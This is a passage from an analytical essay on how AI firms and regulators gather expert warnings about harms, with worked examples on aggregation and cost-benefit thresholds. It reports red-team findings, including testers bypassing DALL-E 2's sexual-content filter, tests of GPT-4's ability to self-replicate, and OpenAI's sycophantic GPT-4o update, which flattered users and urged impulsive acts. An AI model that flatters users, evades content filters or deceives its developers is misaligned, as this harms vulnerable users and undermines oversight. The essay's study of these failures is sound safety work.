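The survey's scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged. They raised it after six experts who tried out the survey thought the original threshold was too low. The "severe" level also covers both a disaster that kills 200 people and one that kills 900,000.

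The two thresholds for catastrophe are also very different. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion, at least a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been imagining five years of very expensive attacks that killed hardly anyone. Others may have been thinking of a third kind of catastrophe on the scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The summary of the result is easy to misread as saying that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks, which would be wrong.

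The risks also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the study didn't collect judgments on how they depend on each other. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same event would set off all 18, the chance would be 10%. Some of the categories also overlap. For example, an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

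The published probabilities are averages, which a few high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so the average may be close to the views of only a few of them.

The choice of experts probably raised the ratings. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as work on AI governance, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and those most worried about AI may have been most likely to accept. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people were eligible to rate environmental harm and 163 to rate AI's lack of transparency. People who choose to work on a danger tend to think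 it is serious, though they may also know more about it.

Most of the participants were specialists in AI and its risks, so the study is weak evidence about what domain experts such as psychiatrists or teachers expect. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when all the participants chose their three main concerns, but only twentieth for severity. A severity scale that runs up to a million deaths may give too little weight to harms that affect many people moderately, which domain experts might care about.

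Nobody has scored any of the forecasts, because the period they cover ends in 2030. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. By that standard, a platform's 2% would count as consistent with the panel's 20%. Scoring will be difficult even in 2030, because someone will have to decide whether democracy has collapsed and which of the two assumptions about safeguards came closer to the truth.

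The organisers could have added questions that could be answered sooner, such as how much money Americans would report losing to internet crime in 2026. These would show who tends to be overconfident, though not who was right about catastrophes.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts judge the chance that the medicines chatbot will poison at least fifty adults in its first year. Dina says 10%, Erik 60% and Farah 20%. Giving everyone equal weight produces an average of 30%:

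(10 + 60 + 20) / 3 = 30

The median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if Erik had said 99%. This protects the result from a careless or extreme answer, but it also means Erik's answer is disregarded if he knows something the others don't. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, medians were much more accurate than the typical participant.

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. One question might be how many calls about paracetamol a certain poison centre received last year. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

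The three figures create four intervals. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the shares that actually occur s₁ to s₄. Cooke measures the gap between them as

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match exactly. With N test questions, the calibration score is

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2ND)

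where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. In words, it is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also rewards precision. In the simplest version, informativeness on one question is

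informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval i takes up. The score is higher when the expert's low and high figures are closer together. Cooke averages it over the questions and multiplies it by calibration to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 100%.

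The table gives invented results for ten test questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's figures are always symmetrical around the centre of the plausible range.

| | Dina | Erik | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Share of the plausible range between low and high figures | 50% | 10% | 30% |
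| Informativeness | 0.37 | 1.76 | 0.79 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Chance of fifty poisonings | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Erik gives much narrower ranges than the others, but the truth fell outside them six times out of ten, so he loses his vote. The combined estimate is

0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 20 = 14.5%

or about half the simple average.

The result can depend on very little evidence. If two of the true answers that fell outside Erik's ranges, one above and one below, had fallen inside, his calibration would have been 0.10, above the cut-off. He would then have had a weight of 24%, and the combined estimate would have been about 26%.

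In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested Cooke's method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions. He left out one question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke objected that leaving out a question is unfair to his method because it gives extra weight to experts who did badly on that question.

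Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested 33 later studies by calculating weights from 80% of the test questions and applying them to the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions, but Cooke's weights gave much narrower ranges, and the final score multiplied calibration by informativeness. The dispute is therefore partly about what makes an estimate good. A company worried about a rare disaster may prefer the wider, better calibrated range.

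The tests also checked test questions against others from the same studies, so they can't show whether an expert who knows last year's poisoning figures will be good at foreseeing a harm nobody has seen. For new AI harms, equal weights or the median seem a sensible default, with Cooke's method as a check where the organisers can find at least ten closely related questions.

### Deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost

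Let p be the probability of a harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a precaution, and A the part of the loss that the precaution would avoid. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the company pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(L − A). The precaution is worthwhile if

C + p(L − A) < pL

which simplifies to

C < pA, or p > C / A

So a company doesn't need to know the probability exactly. It only needs to know whether the probability is above C/A.

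Suppose fifty poisonings would cause $5 million of harm. Making the chatbot add up the paracetamol in different remedies costs $50,000 and would prevent $4 million of that harm. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of the poisonings is above a threshold of 50,000 / 4,000,000, or 1.25%. All three ways of combining the experts' estimates give a probability far above this. Even if the lowest, 14.5%, were ten times too high, the safeguard would still be worthwhile, so the company can install it without settling which estimate is right.

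Delaying the launch by six months to redesign the chatbot would cost $1.25 million, including the benefits its users would miss, and would avoid the whole $5 million, so the threshold for delaying is 25%. The simple average of 30% supports delaying, while the median of 20% and Cooke's 14.5% support launching. With Erik's two extra correct ranges, Cooke's method would also support delaying. If two answers about poison centres could change the decision, it is too close for the method to settle, and the company would do better to spend some money testing the chatbot.

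The order of the decisions matters too. Once the $50,000 safeguard is in place, only $1 million of the possible harm remains, so a delay costing $1.25 million could not be worthwhile even if the poisonings were certain.

The rule has two weaknesses. A company may count the whole cost of a delay, because it pays that cost, but only the part of the loss that courts make it pay. A regulator should count the harm to everyone. The rule also relies on average outcomes, so it suits a company that makes many moderate-sized decisions better than a society facing a loss it could never recover from. It is reasonable to pay more than pA to guard against such a loss, but there is no agreed formula for how much more.

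### When one specialist disagrees with everyone

Suppose nineteen experts give the poisonings a 1% chance and one pharmacist gives them 60%. The median is 1%, which is below the 1.25% threshold for the safeguard. The average is about 4%, which would justify it. But if the panel grew to 272 experts, and the added ones knew little about medicines and also said 1%, the average would be only 1.2%, and the company would do nothing.

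The simplest remedy is to ask the dissenting expert why she disagrees before combining the estimates. Perhaps she entered fifty pairs of cold remedies and the chatbot missed the shared paracetamol in ten of them. Anyone can repeat that test in an afternoon, and the result should change the other nineteen estimates. If she has only a feeling, the company learns that too. The American flu committee of 1976 never examined its own dissenter's reasons in this way.

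The organisers can also estimate each step leading to harm separately, asking pharmacists who is vulnerable and developers how often the chatbot errs. This gives pharmacists' judgments full weight on the questions they know about and excludes their guesses about software.

Summaries can lose a lone warning as easily as averages can. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel AI-written summaries of the experts' comments but also made every original comment available. A report to a company's managers should likewise include the highest estimate and the reason for it, and state whether acting on that estimate would change the decision. It would change the decision about the safeguard, because the median alone does not justify it.

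Acting on every warning raised by only one person would be expensive, and most such warnings are probably wrong. A company could record each one with its date and probability, reply in writing, and later check what happened. If one in twenty proved right, the company could use 5% as a base rate for judging the next. Suppose it receives 100 such warnings a year and could respond to each with a $50,000 safeguard that would prevent a $4 million loss if the warning were right. Acting on all of them would cost $5 million. If five were right, the safeguards would prevent $20 million in losses, but if only one was right, they would prevent less than they cost, and the company should have been more selective.

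## How AI companies and regulators consult experts

Expert advice can prevent harm only if it reaches a company while the product can still change. OpenAI has sought advice on its models in at least four ways since 2022:

| | Who advised | When | About what | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 testing | More than 50 outside experts | From August 2022 | Misuse, bias and dangerous abilities | Prompted fixes beforehand |
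| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's own model designers | Spring 2025 | How the model behaved in conversation | None, as OpenAI released it anyway |
| Clinician network | More than 170 clinicians | The months before October 2025 | Replies to users in distress | Changed the replies and later tests |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Eight researchers and clinicians | From October 2025 | Healthy use, parental controls, an erotic mode | Advice only |

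### The outside testers of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it asked outside experts to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, a practice AI companies call red teaming. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare among the experts' fields, but does not list psychiatry.

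One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound. The supplier required a university address, but the parcel still reached the tester's home. Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing emails if they gave it background on the target, but was poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. The NCSC made much the same distinction in its January 2024 forecast.

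OpenAI admits that its choice of experts influenced what they looked for. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the way OpenAI recruited them probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Such a group could easily miss a harm that is obvious to a hospital psychiatrist. In a footnote to its report, OpenAI does warn that sycophancy can get worse as models grow.

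The testers also worked on early versions. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, judged that GPT-4 could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but the center never had access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe a trade-off in when to test. Early testing leaves more time for changes, though the findings may be out of date by launch. Tests of the finished product are more realistic but happen when the public is already using it.

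OpenAI also asked expert forecasters whether releasing GPT-4 would intensify the race between AI companies. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six. The forecasters had only estimated the effect of a delay, leaving OpenAI to decide whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

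Testers have changed some products. Before OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, testers got around its filter for sexual content by describing things that only look like what it blocks, and OpenAI strengthened the filter. The company has also turned testers' prompts into automatic tests that it can run on later models. But without a set threshold, a company can release a product regardless of what its testers find. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and someone to answer for the risks it finds.

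### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During one stage of training, a model writes responses, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added scores based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made several other changes. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main scoring system, which had been limiting sycophancy.

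The company then reviewed the update in three main ways. The update generally did well on standard tests of behaviour and ability. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also tried the model themselves, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

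OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few people's unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

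The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. A more sycophantic model could score higher because of the behaviour that made it harmful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that the company released the update prematurely.

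It would be easy to make the testers sound more prescient than they were. "Slightly off" names no harm, mechanism or victim, and OpenAI described their unease only after it knew how things had turned out. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and how often its testers felt uneasy about the harmless ones matters a great deal. Suppose one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the others. Then an uneasy feeling means a 25% chance of a serious flaw:

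(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

That would not justify cancelling an update, but it would easily justify another week spent finding out what felt wrong.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but the testers in this episode were designers on OpenAI's staff, not domain experts. A psychiatrist might have recognised the problem with a chatbot that tells people their doubts are justified. OpenAI had little need for an outsider to tell it about sycophancy in general, since the footnote in its own report had mentioned it 25 months earlier.

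### Clinicians and the well-being council

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published worrying findings about heavy ChatGPT users. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers proposed reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe effects appeared months later. The doubts about the study may have been fair, but a reminder is so easy to add that it would have been worthwhile even on weak evidence.

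By October 2025 ChatGPT had the reminders. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also gave the estimates of users in crisis, described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had recently helped by writing model answers, rating ChatGPT's replies or advising on the approach, though this work came 26 months after Østergaard's editorial.

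Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI's automatic scoring rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for an earlier version of GPT-5. These results don't contradict each other, because the two comparisons used different older models. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines it used both to train the model and to score it automatically, so the clinicians' more modest figure is probably the better guide.

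The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of replies. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they called replies acceptable. If each had called half the replies acceptable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, and the midpoint of the observed range, 74%, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each had called 80% acceptable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, only six percentage points below 74%. A company that consults one psychiatrist may therefore get advice that another would reject.

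OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It has not said what score would stop a release.

In 2025 OpenAI announced a council of eight advisers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists their fields as psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction, child development and clinical practice. None specialised in preventing suicide, as the headline of *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* points out. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council meets regularly, and individual members gave early advice on which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. The council's power is limited, since OpenAI writes, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." By June 2026 the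 page named only six members, none of whom it described as a psychiatrist, and gave no reason for the change.

### When advisers objected

That October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. When the company briefed its council on the plan in January 2026, the members opposed it unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age check. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

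Solid evidence supported the warning about minors. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* that the age check at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At that error rate, the check could have let in about 12 million of them without any effort on their part.

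In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. The council was not the feature's only critic. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's writing, some staff disliked the project, and investors saw little profit in it. It suggests that the investors may have been decisive. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have listened to the council alone, and nobody can check the council's warning about dependence, because the feature was never released.

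Outside experts had less influence over ChatGPT for Teens. In August 2026, child safety experts said in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) that OpenAI should have to prove it could be trusted before such products were accepted. Less than seven weeks later, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, reported that some of the promised safeguards were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Its tests support the experts' doubts about the safeguards, but they don't show how many teenagers the failures harmed.

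### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other companies use similar arrangements. Google's 2024 report on its Gemini 1.5 models describes testing by outside groups with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks, which chose their own methods. In December 2025 Anthropic said it was working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts to advise on how Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should respond in conversations about suicide. Neither company says in these descriptions that the outside experts have a veto.

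Meta said it had worked with specialists in critical risk areas before releasing Llama 3.1 in 2024. Anyone could download the model, so Meta could not have withdrawn it in a day, the way OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Expert advice on downloadable models is therefore of little use after release.

Internal review can also fail, as it did at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the company's chatbot rules had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Almost any child psychologist would have objected to them, even one who knew nothing about AI.

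### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to consider the risks of both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse, somewhat circularly, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. If the medicines chatbot counted as high-risk, its makers would probably have to consider parents who give small children an adult dose. A published warning makes it harder for a company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

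These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs the code lists the large-scale risks its model could pose, using sources such as past incidents and what is known about similar models. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Delusions and lost learning aren't among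 the four, so the company examines them only if it decides they are large enough.

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. Since August 2026 the panel has been able to send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission can then investigate. These alerts are the closest thing in the Act to an official channel for expert warnings, because the panel doesn't have to wait for an incident. But the threshold is high, and an outside expert, such as a psychiatrist worried about three patients, would first have to interest the panel in the problem.

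Most other reporting duties begin once something has gone wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines. Under the AI Act, a company must report a serious incident within two days if it badly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident. One of the events it covers, a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, need not have hurt anybody. None of the definition's categories covers a chatbot that worsens someone's delusions.

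The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults domain experts more openly. It publishes its questions to advisory committees and holds the discussions in public, whereas the public learned of the OpenAI council's objections from a newspaper. On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked committee members to imagine a chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression, and then to consider how their advice would change if the product were available without a prescription. The agency does not have to follow the committee's advice.

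The committee considered only part of the problem, because the FDA regulates products according to what their makers intend them for. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, although many people use it for emotional support. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the agency still doesn't review low-risk wellness products for purposes such as managing stress. A company can therefore avoid much of the scrutiny the committee discussed by being careful about what it claims its product does.

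### What drug safety can offer

Medicine has long monitored products for harms after they go on sale. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call for a similar approach to chatbots, with mental health tests before release, then monitoring and reports of adverse events.

A warning can guide that monitoring, as it did with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated babies. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The United States approved the vaccine in August 1998, but its label mentioned the possible harm and official advisers asked for monitoring.

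By early July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination, given about 1.5 million doses. The raw count was therefore no higher than expected, and it proved little about the vaccine, just as the number of published psychosis cases proves little about chatbots. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the reported cases had occurred within a week of a dose. The CDC recommended a pause and began larger studies, which confirmed the danger. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

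The system worked because someone had named the harm in advance, so doctors and officials knew what to look for. But it also led to the withdrawal of a vaccine that caused perhaps one extra case in 10,000 babies, while rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries. Replacement vaccines did not arrive until 2006.

European regulators require companies that want to sell a new medicine to submit a plan. The plan must list "important potential risks", meaning harms that the company suspects but has not confirmed, and explain how the company will watch for them.

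Regulators also have a simple way to spot unusual patterns when they don't know how many people take a drug. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a certain harm with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a reporting scheme for chatbots receives 1,000 reports about one product, 40 of which mention delusions, and 5,000 about its rivals, 50 of which do. The ratio is

(40 / 1,000) / (50 / 5,000) = 4

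Drug regulators often look more closely when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. A high ratio doesn't prove causation, and publicity can distort it. If newspapers link one chatbot with delusions, people will report more delusions involving that chatbot.

### A register of dated warnings

A register for AI could combine the drug companies' list of suspected harms with the scoring of forecasts. Here is an invented entry:

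| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Named harm | Delusions get worse in adults who have had psychosis before |
| Mechanism | The chatbot agrees with false beliefs |
| Early sign | It endorses the delusion in some of 200 test conversations |
| Threshold for action | More than 10 of the 200 |
| Action | Delay the release until it passes |
| Forecast | 60% chance that psychiatrists in a named region record at least ten such cases by the end of 2027 |
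| Later score | An independent checker searches the region's records in 2028 |

The early sign matters most because it lets a company act before anyone is ill. Experts should choose the sign and the threshold before the tests begin because, as the GPT-4o launch shows, it is tempting to discount an inconvenient sign when the other numbers look good. The cost-loss rule can help set the threshold.

A test of this size would separate good models from bad ones fairly well. A model that endorsed delusions 2% of the time would fail fewer than one time in 300, and one that did so 10% of the time would pass about one time in a hundred. But a model that did so 5% of the time would usually pass, and that rate might still be far too high for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

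The entry should also record what the company did in response, so that whoever checks it in 2028 doesn't mistake a harm the company prevented for a false alarm.

Much of the register exists in pieces:

| Part | What exists | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Companies' safety reports, testers' notes and published lists of risks | Dates, probabilities and a way in for experts whom no company has asked |
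| Early sign | Tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and replies to people in crisis | Reports of near misses |
| Threshold | Company rules for severe risks such as biological weapons | Public thresholds for harms such as delusions and lost learning |
| Later score | Incident databases and methods for scoring forecasts | Someone with the job of checking, and access to health and usage records |

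Near misses may be the most valuable information still missing. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely used system for this. Automatic monitoring won't catch them all. In one study they cite, people rather than software reported 38.3% of the incidents in live generative AI services. The Danish student's family and doctors knew about his illness long before anyone connected it with his chat log.

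### Objections to a register

Expert testing takes a lot of time and money, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, and small companies may not be able to afford it. If fifty experts each worked for 40 hours at $150 an hour, the bill would be $300,000. That is trivial for a product with the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports, but it could bankrupt a start-up. A shared register would let small companies reuse tests that larger ones or governments had paid for. Delay is often a bigger problem than the bill, so experts should begin well before the planned launch.

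Companies could also bias the register by choosing friendly experts or paying them. OpenAI picked its own council, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers who get early access to a model may gain an advantage in their research or business. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Such ties make the panel's conclusions harder to trust, though they don't show that the conclusions were wrong. A public body could choose the experts, pay them from a levy on all companies and publish their interests and any dissent. Scoring the experts would also help, because an expert who always reassures the industry would have a visible record of misses.

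Independence also depends on whether a company's staff can talk to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that safety staff need close contact with outside experts and that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid. OpenAI disputes their account and calls the matter a breach of trust (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Whoever is right, staff will share less if they don't know what they are allowed to share, so a company that wants outside advice should put the rules in writing.

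Companies' lawyers may prefer that nobody write warnings down, because a dated warning that the company ignored would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web. American drug regulations address part of this problem by stating that a company's report of a suspected side effect is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused it. A law could protect entries in the register in the same way and still leave companies liable for how they responded to them. Keeping no record would not protect companies much, because experts such as Østergaard publish their warnings anyway.

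Some warnings are dangerous to publish because a precise account of how a model could help make a weapon might help someone make one. A regulator could keep these warnings and their dates sealed until it was safe to assess their accuracy publicly.

The hardest problem may be the number of alarms. Sidhu and colleagues report that frequent alerts already burden the people who monitor AI systems. If a register held 100 entries and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm at every release, staff would face an average of five false alarms per release and would soon learn to dismiss them. If each entry's chance were one in 300, they would face about one false alarm every three releases. Reducing false alarms that far requires larger tests, fewer entries or higher thresholds, but higher thresholds miss more real problems. Each entry should therefore expire on a set date unless the experts who wrote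 it renew it with new evidence.
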